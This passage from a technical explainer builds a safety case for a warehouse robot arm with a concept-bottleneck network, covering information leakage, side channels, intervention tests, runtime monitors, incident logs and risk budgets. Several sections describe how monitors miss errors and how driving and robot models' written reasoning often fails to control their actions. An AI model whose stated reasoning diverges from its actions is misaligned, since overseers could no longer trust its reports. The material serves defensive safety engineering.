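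This is good evidence that leakage doesn't always make corrections useless. But the experiments measure average accuracy on birds, and a safety case is mostly about rare failures. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage may make corrections much less effective when conditions change, and doesn't try to refute the concern that models may exploit accidental patterns such as the floor colour. Unlike the bird classifier, a robot can often stop if its concepts aren't sufficient for a decision.

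Whether leakage threatens the arm's top goal depends on what the extra information can do. Let r be a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the picture without a named meaning. In the original formula, the arm starts if c2 − 3 × c1 is above zero, where c1 is the value for "person within reach" and c2 the value for "box in view". Suppose the developers change it to

y = c2 − 3 × c1 − r.

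Now r can only keep the arm from moving. Whenever c1 is at least 0.5, y is at most −0.5, even if nobody knows what r represents. If the formula added r instead, y could reach 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the arm could start on a "yes". So the team can accept unnamed information that only keeps the arm still, if standing still is safe. Such information would still weaken the diagnosis claim, because an investigator would see the arm stop without a named reason.

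### Looking for side channels

In the formula with r, the extra information has its own input, so r is also a side channel. Side channels include skip connections, which carry the output of an early layer past the concept layer, and residual paths, which compute a correction from the picture and add it to the result of the concepts. Memory can also be a side channel because it can carry information from earlier pictures, even if the current picture reaches the decision part only through the concepts.

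In the structural check, an engineer works backward from the motors, listing everything the decision part reads, including memory and the robot's joint angles, and tracing each item to its source. The engineer then deletes the concept layer from the resulting diagram. If any route still leads from the camera to the motors, there is a side channel that bypasses the concepts. This check should use the program installed on the robot, because a design drawing may omit a connection added later.

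The engineer can then confirm the result by running the no-bypass test on 1,000 different pictures with the same concept values. Even a tiny difference between the motor commands means that some information from the picture bypassed the concepts. If the network has memory, the engineer has to replace whole recordings, because replacing a single picture might leave the current command unchanged and affect only later ones.

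Joint angles are harder to deal with because the arm can't move accurately without them. They also depend on earlier images. If a picture of a box started a swing to the left, the angles still contain information about the picture a second later. The team doesn't have to remove this route if it can prove that the arm stops on "yes" at every joint angle.

The network trained in the two cells would pass the structural check, because the floor colour affects the motors through the concept value. Engineers have to change the concept values directly to find this kind of leakage.

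### Changing one concept at a time

In an intervention test, engineers change one concept, hold everything else fixed and compare the action with the specification. For the arm, the procedure could be:

1. Write down the required action for each change before running anything.
2. Select recorded scenes from the whole operational design domain (ODD), including kneeling people and both floor colours.
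3. Run each scene unchanged, then overwrite the concept with its own value. This should change nothing, and if it does, the test equipment is faulty.
4. Overwrite the concept with several values that the network has actually produced for "yes" and "no".
5. Count the actions that differ from the written requirement.

The two directions of change support different claims:

| Scene with a box waiting | New value | Required action | Meaning of a failure |
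|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody within reach | Yes | Stay still | The arm can start despite a "yes", so the decision claim or the no-bypass claim is false |
| Person within reach | No | Start, in simulation only | Something else also stops the arm, so the log gives an incomplete reason |

A suitable pass criterion for the first row is that the arm stays still in all of 299 separate scenes. As with the traffic signs, this puts the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence if the scenes are independent and representative. If the decision part is small enough, a proof that covers every value is better. The criterion for the second row can be less strict because failures there are safe, but the diagnosis claim still requires the right cause in 9 cases out of 10.

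The test result depends heavily on which new values the engineer chooses. If an engineer overwrote "person present" with 1 in the network from the two cells, the arm would stop every time and the network would pass, even though the arm would move at 0.51. An engineer can catch this simply by replacing the soft values with the network's own yes-or-no answers, as Skirzyński and colleagues did. This changes none of the reported concepts, so any change in the action must come from other information in the values. In the fenced cell, replacing 0.51 with 1 would stop an arm that had been moving, which would reveal the leakage.

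Skirzyński and colleagues used this test to explain why correcting a model's concepts made it less accurate. They trained models to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, using concepts that a language model had written. When they corrected every concept, the standard bottleneck's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Substituting the models' own answers caused a similar drop, so the models had been relying on leakage.

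Intervention tests can also mislead if they create combinations of concepts that never occur. For the traffic sign recogniser, an engineer might change "triangular" to "no" and leave a roadwork sign's other concepts unchanged. The result is a sign without a shape, so the decision part's response is poor evidence of how it would behave on real roads. The engineer could also change "round" to "yes", or edit the picture so that the concept predictor produces a complete set of values. Editing the picture tests both parts of the network at once, so it is harder to tell which part caused a failure.

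Holding the other concepts fixed causes a further problem if they leak information about the one under test. Suppose the value of "box in view" is slightly lower whenever somebody stands in front of the box. After an engineer changes "person within reach" to "no", the lower value still indicates a person, and the arm may stay still because of it.

Good results are also less informative for models that represent each concept as a long list of numbers instead of a single value. Parisini and colleagues found that such models can respond better to corrections even when they leak more. Their paper cites earlier bird experiments in which removing up to 90% of one such model's concepts barely changed its accuracy. That model can't have been getting most of its accuracy from the named concepts.

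Finally, an intervention can't change a concept that isn't on the model's concept list. In one of Skirzyński and colleagues' experiments, 40% of the test robots had a foot shape that the list didn't cover. With every listed concept corrected, the bottleneck classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. A probe could read the missing foot shape from one of the other models with 99% accuracy, but that model made little use of it.

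### Instructions that a robot encodes but does not follow

Robot policies can also encode information without using it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the requested object but kept the scene the same to test whether robots follow their instructions. For example, a robot that had learned to put the tomato sauce in the basket might be told to put in the nearby barbecue sauce instead. The new object was always visible and within reach.

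The researchers tested two vision-language-action models (VLAs), π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which also learn to predict future images. The simulated tests used LIBERO-Object, a set of ten scenes with six objects each. The researchers also tested the two VLAs on physical robots in six scenes. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached for each object and completed the task with it.

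| Setting | Model | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Physical robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
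| Physical robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

With the original instructions, all four models completed at least 98% of the simulated tasks. An ordinary test would have overstated how well they follow instructions, because the scene alone was usually enough for them to choose an object. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5 still completed the original task in 64.9% of runs.

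The models did respond to language. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, an unrelated sentence reduced π0.5's success rate from 98.0% to 11.7%. Changing the instruction also altered the movements the models were preparing in their intermediate layers, though not enough to redirect them to the new object.

Jiang and colleagues then trained probes to identify the requested object from the two VLAs' internal activity. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, both before and after the models were fine-tuned for the tasks. This is not very surprising, because the probes read the part of the network that processes the instruction, which had just received the object's name. But it does rule out the explanation that the network had lost the name.

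Other measurements suggest where the instruction loses influence. Jiang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the action through the network's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly one part of the input affects another. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% in LIBERO, about 10% on the physical robot and under 2% in another simulator. In one example, the part of the network that represented "BBQ sauce" still attended to the tomato sauce. Fine-tuning had also made the representation of instructions vary more with the scene and less with the requested object. Jiang and colleagues state that none of these measurements establishes a causal mechanism.

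For a safety case, the main lesson is that a probe can read a concept accurately even when the robot's actions don't depend on it. Suppose a display used such a probe to show which object a robot was about to pick up. On a physical robot with GR00T N1.7, the display would name the requested object almost every time, but the robot would go for the original one in 94.2% of the runs with a changed instruction. These percentages don't carry over to the warehouse arm, because "person within reach" comes from the camera and not from an instruction. But the arm could also learn to base its actions on the surroundings, such as the ceiling lights, even though a probe could accurately read "person" from its activity. The test set should therefore include scenes where the concept appears without its usual surroundings, and scenes where those surroundings appear without the concept.

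### Whether written reasoning causes the action

A VLA's written reasoning can also be accurate without controlling the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that is faithful to how the model chose its action. Under their strict definition, changing a step in the text must change the action through the steps that follow, and the image must not be able to restore the old action by another route. For example, if an engineer replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the planned path must turn right.

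They also prove that consistency between the picture, the text and the path is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of faithfulness. In 200 driving scenes, they compared NVIDIA's Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned a better path even when its reasoning was no better or was worse.

Removing or replacing the written reasoning is a more direct test. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained driving models to write their reasoning before planning a path. Removing information about the car's own motion and its route sharply reduced the planning scores, but removing the reasoning made little difference. *CausalDriveBench* used contradictory reasoning that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. This reasoning had no measurable influence on the path that the newer Alpamayo 1.5 planned.

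Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, got a different result with the same model. They trained a separate monitor to estimate, word by word, whether Alpamayo's reasoning would be correct, and to steer the choice of words when it probably wouldn't be. The share of correct reasoning, as judged by another AI model, rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. They did not change the driving model, so any change in its driving had to come from the text.

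In 300 difficult simulated drives, collisions fell from 46 (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%). But across all 888 drives they fell only from 144 to 136, so in the other 588 they rose from 98 to 104. A drive counted as difficult if the unsteered model strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. Some of those drives may have gone unusually badly by chance, in which case a second attempt would look better even without an improvement. This can't easily explain the whole effect, because a simpler method that picked the best of four reasoning texts left the collision rate in the difficult drives unchanged.

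Differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement. *CausalDriveBench* compared planned paths, while Karnik and colleagues let the car drive, so small changes could add up. Alpamayo may also respond more to plausible text than to an order to brake on a clear road. Neither explanation has been tested directly, so a manufacturer would need to run both kinds of test on its own vehicle.

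Karnik and colleagues also steered DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. Steering raised the share of correct statements about whether the arm was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success hardly changed, from 78.86% to 78.26%. Without steering, the gripper made the movement described in the model's text in only 9.0% of cases. It moved the opposite way in 14.9% and did not noticeably move in the rest. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, since the model can generate text about a grasp while the arm is still approaching, but a harmless explanation is less plausible for the opposite movements.

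They then replaced the reasoning in 100 simulated runs:

| Reasoning given to DeepThinkVLA | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct | 89% |
| Opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and with 100 runs the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points. But if the arm had consistently carried out the opposite actions, it would have failed far more often.

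*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect in the same model. The researchers used LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, and gave the model an instruction that named the wrong object. In 600 runs, the model wrote its reasoning from this wrong instruction. In another 600, the researchers inserted the reasoning it would have written from the correct instruction. The correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, which recovered a little over half of the lost success but left the rate 38.0 points below that with a correct instruction.

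These results are compatible. DeepThinkVLA seems to use the name of an object in its reasoning when the scene alone doesn't determine which object to choose, and to ignore statements about its gripper when the camera image provides the same information. So a safety case can't make the general claim that a robot "acts on its reasoning". For the warehouse arm, the team would have to test whether the sentence "a person is within reach" affects the arm's actions in scenes where the camera image alone would lead it to move.

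### Remedies and their cost

Hard concepts are the simplest remedy for leakage. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, models with hard concepts and independently trained parts had leakage scores close to zero. Makonnen and colleagues note that hard concepts can still leak, though less than soft ones. For instance, "box in view" might wrongly switch to "yes" whenever a lorry is at the dock.

The accuracy lost by using hard concepts depends mainly on whether the concept list is complete. The traffic sign recogniser, whose concepts fully describe each sign, was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network. Parisini and colleagues found much larger losses when they removed a significant fraction of the concepts from other tasks. Even with perfect values for the remaining concepts, accuracy fell from 100% to 83.6% on birds and from almost 100% to 84.0% on skin lesions.

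Developers can also limit leakage during joint training by giving concept errors more weight. Parisini and colleagues found that this reduced leakage until it levelled off above zero, and that weights above about 10 often made the models less accurate or increased leakage. The extra penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends makes a model respond better to corrections, but it is designed to leave the additional information in place. It added about 10% to the training time of one model.

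Removing a side channel can greatly reduce performance if the model depends on it. Espinosa Zarlenga's two bird models differed by almost 26 percentage points, which roughly measures how much the 500 unnamed inputs helped when only 22 concepts were available. The difference would probably be smaller with a more complete list of concepts.

The remedies tried so far for written reasoning improve the text, but the model can still choose its actions directly from the image. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for consistency between the scene, its reasoning and its path. Their faithfulness score rose by 18% compared with training on path errors alone, and driving performance remained competitive. However, the score measures consistency, which they prove doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Karnik and colleagues' monitor increased Alpamayo's computing time by about 81%, to 2.27 seconds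 per step on a data-centre processor. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 32 metres in that time.

For the arm trained in the two cells, hard concepts would turn both 0.51 and 0.58 into "yes". If the team then retrained the decision part to stop on every "yes", the arm would be safe on either floor but would also stop for people behind the fence. If 20 people an hour passed the fence and the arm stopped for ten seconds each time, it would lose 200 seconds an hour, or 5.6% of its working time. A concept for the fence could recover that time, but it would need a perception claim as strict as the one for people, because a false report of a fence would let the arm move next to a person. It would be easier for the installer to enter a fixed setting for each cell, since fences don't move.

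## Using the concept layer in operation

In operation, the warehouse arm's network produces new concept values ten times a second. A monitor can check these values while the arm is running, investigators can study them after an accident, and engineers can compare them before and after a software update. Operators may also be able to correct them. Each use needs its own evidence, because pre-release tests don't show whether a monitor reacts in time or whether an operator corrects the right value.

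### Checking concepts while the arm is running

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system in operation and triggers a response, such as stopping the arm, when it finds a problem. The simplest kind applies rules to the concepts from a single picture. If the network reports both "gripper open" and "gripper holding a box", one report must be wrong. Like the plausibility rules for traffic signs, these rules can't detect a mistake that describes a possible scene, such as a false report of an empty cell with a waiting box.

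Rules about time can catch some of these mistakes. People don't vanish from the middle of a cell, so a monitor could stop the arm if "person within reach" changes to "no" before the network has reported "person at the edge". This would protect a worker who walks up to the pallet and kneels behind it, but not someone whom the network never detected. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that engineers may have to add a perception module for every new concept in such rules. It proposes comparing embeddings instead, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from a scene. This avoids the extra modules, but a supervisor can't check the distance between two embeddings by looking at the cell.

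An independent sensor can detect people who never appear in the concept values. For example, a thermal camera could stop the arm whenever it detects a warm body in the zone but the status line shows "no".

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends specifying five things for each monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who resolves the event. For the thermal camera, the deadline could be 0.2 seconds, and the shift supervisor could resolve the event.

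### Detection rate, false alarms and time to react

The detection rate is the share of dangerous events for which the monitor raises an alarm early enough. The time to react is the interval between the alarm and the harm. The false alarm rate measures how often the monitor raises an alarm when there is no danger. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, measure it as the share of successful attempts with an alarm at any point, but alarms per hour are more useful for an arm that runs all day. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that an alarm isn't false just because somebody intervened and nothing happened. To decide whether an alarm was false, the team should therefore check the pictures for a person instead of counting injuries.

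The earlier figures were three approaches an hour while a box is waiting, one miss in 1,000, and a hit in a fifth of unintended starts. At these rates, the arm hits a person about once in 1,700 hours. A thermal camera that catches 60% of the misses would extend this to about 4,200 hours. The camera would have to catch 59 of every 60 misses to meet the operator's limit of one contact in 100,000 hours.

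To show that rate with 95% confidence, the camera would have to catch about 180 misses in a row. The network misses someone only once in 333 hours, so collecting 180 misses would take almost seven years, the same time it would take to test the network without a monitor. Engineers can stage misses by asking people to kneel behind the pallet, but they can stage only the kinds they already know about.

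The safety case should also credit the monitor with less than its measured detection rate. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* of a monitor that detects 85 of about 200 dangerous failures of a stop sign recogniser, or 42.5%. They credit it with only 30%, the lower limit at 99.99% confidence.

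False stops are a problem too. The camera takes 36,000 pictures an hour. If one in 10,000 triggers a false alarm and each stop lasts 30 seconds, the arm loses 108 seconds an hour, or 3% of its working time. With a detection rate of 60%, there would be 2,000 false alarms for every real one. A supervisor who has restarted the arm 2,000 times without finding anybody probably won't look carefully the next time.

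The team could reduce false alarms by requiring three suspicious images in a row, but that would delay the alarm. Someone who enters the 2.0-metre zone at 1.6 metres per second is within the arm's 1.5-metre reach after 0.31 seconds.

| Step | Alarm after one picture | Alarm after three pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first picture | Up to 0.10 s | Up to 0.10 s |
| Wait for two more pictures | None | 0.20 s |
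| Compute the result | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| Stop the arm | 0.07 s | 0.07 s |
| Total | 0.20 s | 0.40 s |

Only the alarm after one picture is fast enough. With a zone of 2.2 metres, the person would need 0.44 seconds, so the slower alarm would also work, but more people would trigger a stop. Computing time can also be a problem. In a comparison of robot monitors in *ReAP* (2026), running times ranged from 10 to 776 milliseconds, and the slowest would take more than twice the 0.31 seconds available.

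### Shared blind spots

Suppose the thermal camera misses one approach in 100. If its misses were independent of the network's, both would fail in one approach in 100,000. But if the pallet also blocks the thermal camera's view of half the people the network misses, both fail in one approach in 2,000, 50 times as often.

A more serious problem is that a monitor that reads the arm's own network is limited to what that network represents. If a kneeling worker leaves almost no trace in the network's internal activity, the concept values, the rules that use them and any probe all lack information about the worker.

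Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this weakness in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, using a network that detects runways. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles, another checked properties of the picture such as brightness, and a third, internal monitor looked for unusual activity in the last layer before the network's output. On ordinary test pictures, the internal monitor caught a fifth of the network's errors and rejected fewer correct results than the other two. When the researchers added strong noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the pictures. The internal monitor caught only 6% of these errors, while the picture monitor caught all of them.

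The comparison makes the picture monitor look better than it is, because that monitor rejected every noisy picture, including those the network got right. On pictures with a medium level of frosted blur, each monitor caught only about 16% of the errors. A separate source of information therefore helps only if it is sensitive to the particular problem. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors on ordinary pictures, but they also rejected correct results for 31% of all pictures.

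*RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor with its own network, which learns from camera images and the robot's state and actions, so it doesn't need to read the control network's activity. But if both networks use the same camera, glare on the lens can still obscure the images both receive.

### Experiments with robots and cars

Monitors can use readable features without losing accuracy. In simulated tasks with the π0.5 model, Ahmed and colleagues' monitor of named features caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that used all the internal activity caught 95%, with 6% false alarms. The named-feature monitor also raised the alarm sooner, typically 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other monitor. But when a physical robot stacked cups, their best monitor caught every failure with the second cup and none with the first. The operator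 had stopped those early failures before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned to recognise.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a probe to estimate how much of a task remains, using data from successful attempts. Their monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind schedule. At a false alarm rate of 5% in simulation, it caught 19% of failures by halfway through the episode and 64% by the end. An alarm this slow might save a failed lift, but it wouldn't protect a person who is 0.31 seconds away.

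On a physical robot that poured coffee beans, the monitor scored 0.26, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans may barely change the model's internal activity. If so, both the model and the monitor would fail to detect the spill. But another monitor that read the same activity scored 0.74, and their own method scored 0.84 after training on other tasks. The cause is uncertain because there were only 20 runs of this task.

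*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) compared the written reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, with its planned path. People judged 50 of 150 texts unreliable, mostly because the texts made claims about the scene that the camera images didn't support. In 26 of the other 100, the path didn't match the text. The best monitor was a language model given the text, the path and the car's position relative to the lanes. It found 21 of the 26 mismatches, with 4 false alarms.

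When used to warn of danger, the same monitor flagged 7 of 9 unsafe paths and 18 of 91 safe ones. A simple rule based on the two-second distance to other road users flagged 4 of the unsafe paths and 33 of the safe ones. Nine unsafe paths is a very small sample, and the monitor flagged only 7 of 15 further unsafe paths. People had also already removed the unreliable texts, which gave the monitor an advantage it would not have on the road.

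In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), combining separate detectors for erratic movements and for lack of progress gave earlier and more reliable warnings than using either alone.

### What a concept log can establish

Suppose the arm hits a worker and its log contains these entries. As before, the arm starts if y = c2 − 3 × c1 is above zero.

| Time | c1, "person within reach" | c2, "box in view" | y | Status line | Arm |
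|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07.1 | 0.31 | 0.92 | −0.01 | No | Still |
| 14:02:07.2 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.08 | No | Starts |
| 14:02:07.9 | 0.86 | 0.92 | −1.66 | Yes | Moving |

The log shows that the network's output was "no" when the arm started and "yes" 0.7 seconds later. If the saved picture shows a worker kneeling within reach, the "no" was a detection failure.

The log alone can't show why the arm started, because a multi-task network could produce the same entries. The investigator also needs evidence from intervention tests that the motors depend on c1. In a bottleneck without a side channel, changing c1 from 0.28 to 0.90 gives y = −1.78, so the arm would have stayed still if the network had detected the worker properly.

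A log also omits distinctions that its concepts don't cover. When a language model explained failures from Ahmed and colleagues' feature records, 85% to 89% of its answers about the simulated OpenVLA robot matched the record, yet it usually chose the wrong type of failure. A mechanical rule that used the same records did about as well, so the main problem was probably that the records lacked the necessary information. On the physical robot, features for holding a lid were briefly active in attempts where the hand never grasped it. Investigators should therefore compare the log with the video.

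*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what a robot's records should include, such as software and hardware versions, the task, observations, proposed and executed actions, interventions and timing. A usable concept log also needs:

- **Exact values.** A log with only "no" would hide the difference between 0.28 and 0.05.
- **Definitions and thresholds.** The investigator has to know what "within reach" meant on the day of the accident.
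- **One clock.** If the camera and motor clocks differ by 0.2 seconds, nobody can tell whether a "yes" came just before or just after the start.
- **Pictures and memory.** Without them, engineers can't rerun the network to find out why c1 was low.

At one byte per number, the arm's pictures take up about 33 gigabytes an hour. The team could keep only the 30 seconds around each stop, alarm or collision, or about 280 megabytes per event. It should also save random periods, because a near miss that triggered no alarm would otherwise leave no pictures. The team must also keep any recordings the law requires.

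### Deciding which evidence survives an update

Retraining can change what a concept value responds to while its name stays the same. Suppose the team retrains the arm on winter recordings in which nearly everybody wears a reflective jacket. The new c1 may respond mainly to jackets. It would do very well on a test set from the same winter but miss a visitor in a dark coat.

The names engineers assign to features after training can change even if the robot's own network doesn't. When Ahmed and colleagues trained their feature-finding network twice on the same robot model, from different random starting values, the two versions shared only 81% to 83% of their named features. An engineer who retrains a feature-finding network should therefore check every name again.

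The team can decide which evidence to keep in six steps:

1. List everything that changed, including thresholds, labelling instructions, cameras and the site, and confirm by comparing files that the rest is identical.
2. For each item of evidence, list the parts it depends on. Keep it only if none of them changed.
3. Run the old and new concept predictors on the same pictures and look at every disagreement. If each misses 10 of 2,000 people but not the same 10, the miss rate is unchanged and the danger is not.
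4. Repeat the affected tests, using new pictures for the final result.
5. Measure the monitor's detection rate again, because the new network may miss different people.
6. Run the new version beside the old one without connecting it to the motors, and keep the old version ready in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

| Change to the arm | Evidence that can survive | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|---|
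| New weights in the concept predictor only | Proof about the decision part, wiring check | Concept tests, monitor tests, diagnosis trials |
| New weights in the decision part only | Concept tests | Proof about the decision part, intervention tests, tests of the whole arm |
| Joint retraining of both parts | Wiring check, if the connections are the same | All tests and proofs that depend on the weights |
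| New camera or camera position | Proof about the decision part | Concept tests, monitor tests |
| New definition of "within reach" | Wiring check, arithmetic of the decision part | Labels, concept tests, argument that the arm stops in time |

The proof about the decision part still holds when the concept predictor is replaced, because it covers every concept value between 0 and 1. If engineers had only tested the decision part on values that the old predictor produced, they would have to repeat those tests too.

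### Signs that the arm has left its operational design domain

Evidence can also stop being valid without an update, when conditions leave the operational design domain (ODD). Some limits are easy to measure directly. The arm's ODD requires 200 to 800 lux, so a light meter can stop the arm when a lamp fails. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) suggests learning human-readable rules for when perception becomes unreliable and applying them while the car is driving.

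Indirect signs include more false stops, more corrections by supervisors, and more concept values close to a threshold. A change in how often a concept appears is also a warning. If people usually come within reach six times an hour, the network should report about 48 approaches in an eight-hour shift. If arrivals are independent, a shift would have 30 or fewer by chance less than 1% of the time. Either fewer people came or the network missed more of them, and the team needs an independent count, for example from a sensor on the gate, to tell which.

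Kläs and colleagues warn against stating a numerical detection rate in a safety case for most detectors of unfamiliar conditions. Engineers can measure how often such a detector raises false alarms inside the ODD, but they have no representative sample of conditions outside it. They can, however, estimate how often a specific check works, such as using GPS to detect that a car has left Germany. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails in undetected cases outside the ODD.

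Staying inside the ODD does not guarantee correct output either. In Dario and colleagues' experiment with ordinary pictures, 77% of the runway detector's errors occurred on pictures that the position check had accepted.

### When a person can correct a concept

An operator can overrule a concept only if the action depends on it, as in a bottleneck. Simulated corrections often look very useful. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), researchers used the correct labels to strengthen the concepts present in each picture, and accuracy on a large set of photographs rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. Even with correct labels, 2.7% of the originally right answers became wrong.

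The benefit is less certain when people make the corrections. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested 12 dermatology specialists and trainees on skin images and 104 people on blackjack. Seven of the 12 changed at least one concept, as did 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could. Participants agreed with the models more often, but they weren't significantly more accurate, and their trust was sometimes misplaced.

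*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger studies with 705 people in total. When participants sorted fraudulent from legitimate emails, they were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with the model's answer alone and 83% with its concepts, whether or not they could correct the concepts. The concepts helped more when the model was wrong. In those cases, people were right 68% of the time if they could see the concepts, compared with 55% if they saw only the answer. Across both studies, being able to correct the concepts helped only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people used the option.

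A supervisor who can see the whole cell hardly needs a network to find a person in it. The supervisor also has no time to correct the network if it misses someone. The supervisor's claim allowed five seconds to read the display, but a person who enters the zone can be within the arm's reach in 0.31 seconds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves such fast hazards to automatic protection and gives people the ambiguous decisions that they have enough time to make, such as whether to resume work after a stop.

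Corrections in that situation can be dangerous. The network misses a person in one approach in 1,000. If supervisors wrongly change 1% of its correct "yes" reports to "no", those changes will make the arm start beside people about ten times as often as the network's misses do. The team should let anyone at the cell change "no" to "yes", but accept a change from "yes" to "no" only after somebody has checked behind the pallet, and only for one lift. The log should keep the network's original value next to the correction, so an investigator can tell whether the network or the supervisor was wrong.

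## Assembling the argument and judging how much it is worth

The writer of the warehouse arm's safety case has to combine its separate claims into one argument and decide whether the total risk is acceptable. If the risk target is strict, the concept layer isn't sufficient evidence by itself, because nobody can run enough trials to show that it misses people rarely enough. It can still cover a small gap in a certified sensor's protection, and a few thousand trials may be enough to support that use.

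### The allowance for each encounter

Suppose the operator moves the arm to a busier cell, where people come within reach ten times an hour and a box is always waiting. The operator now tolerates one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d. Any time the arm starts while a person is within reach counts as a dangerous failure, even if the arm hits nobody.

A million hours contain 10 million encounters. As before, m is the chance that the network misses the person, d the chance that the decision part starts the arm although the concepts are right, and b the chance that something outside the concepts starts it. The writer therefore has to show that

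m + d + b ≤ 1 / 10,000,000.

Even if d and b are zero, the 3/n rule requires 30 million encounters without a miss. At ten encounters an hour, one arm would need 342 years. A thousand arms would need about four months, but the count would start again whenever the team retrained the network. A more realistic test of 3,000 encounters can only show that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. That would still allow up to one dangerous failure every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the target rate.

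The concept layer doesn't shorten this test, since a network without one would need the same 30 million encounters to show that it stays still often enough. The layer helps with d and b, because engineers can prove that the arm stays still whenever c1, the value for "person within reach", is at least 0.5, and can trace the wiring to rule out a side channel. Intervention tests couldn't replace the proofs. Even if the arm stays still in every one of 299 scenes, d could be as high as 1%, 100,000 times the whole allowance.

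Proofs can be wrong too. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the engineers overlooked a side channel, and that such a channel would start the arm in one encounter in 1,000. This possibility adds one in a million, ten times the allowance, to the expected value of b. A second engineer should therefore repeat the trace without seeing the first result.

### A certified scanner and the gap it leaves

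A certified laser scanner changes the calculation, because it stops the arm whenever it detects something in the zone, whatever the network computes. Suppose its rating is two dangerous failures in 10 million hours, which uses a fifth of the allowance. The rating covers faults inside the scanner, but not people it can't detect from its position. This scanner has to ignore the space above the pallet, or the boxes would keep stopping the arm. Somebody in the next aisle could therefore reach across the pallet without triggering it.

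Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is such a reach. Only the network protects these people, so the hourly rate of dangerous failures is at most

0.0000002 + 10 × 0.0001 × (m + d + b),

where m, d and b now refer only to reaches across the pallet. To keep the total within 0.000001, the sum in brackets must be at most 0.0008, or one in 1,250. If d and b are zero, the team can show this with 3,750 independent staged reaches without a miss, instead of 30 million encounters. The possible side channel also matters much less, since the scanner would stop the arm in nearly every encounter in which the channel could start it.

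The complete argument has five claims and a set of conditions:

| Claim | Evidence | Contribution per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner stops the arm for anybody in the area it covers | Certificate, installation test along the whole edge of the zone | 0.0000002 |
| At most one encounter in 10,000 is a reach across the pallet | 30,000 encounters on video, reviewed by people, without one | Included in the next row |
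| The network misses at most one of these reaches in 1,250 | 3,750 staged reaches without a miss | 0.0000008 |
| The decision part never starts the arm when c1 is at least 0.5 | Arithmetic on the installed weights | Zero, if the proof is right |
| The picture affects the motors only through the concepts | Trace of the installed program, tests with swapped pictures | Zero, if the trace is complete |
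| Conditions: at most ten encounters an hour, 200 to 800 lux, motors obey a stop | Gate counter, light meter, stop tests | None while they hold |

Recording 30,000 encounters takes 125 days of continuous operation. A solid panel behind the pallet would remove the gap and probably cost less. The safety case would then need no credit for the network. The concept layer could still help engineers investigate near misses, and it could avoid some stops by slowing the arm before people reach the scanner's zone.

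As with the thermal camera, multiplying the network's miss rate by the scanner's is wrong if the misses are correlated, for example because the boxes hide the same people from both. Rates of, say, one in 1,000 for the network and one in 10,000 for the scanner give a combined rate of one in 10 million only if the misses are independent. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, call this correlation the key factor in how much a second, different system adds. They give the example of the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that redundant parts may share software, communication, calibration or power.

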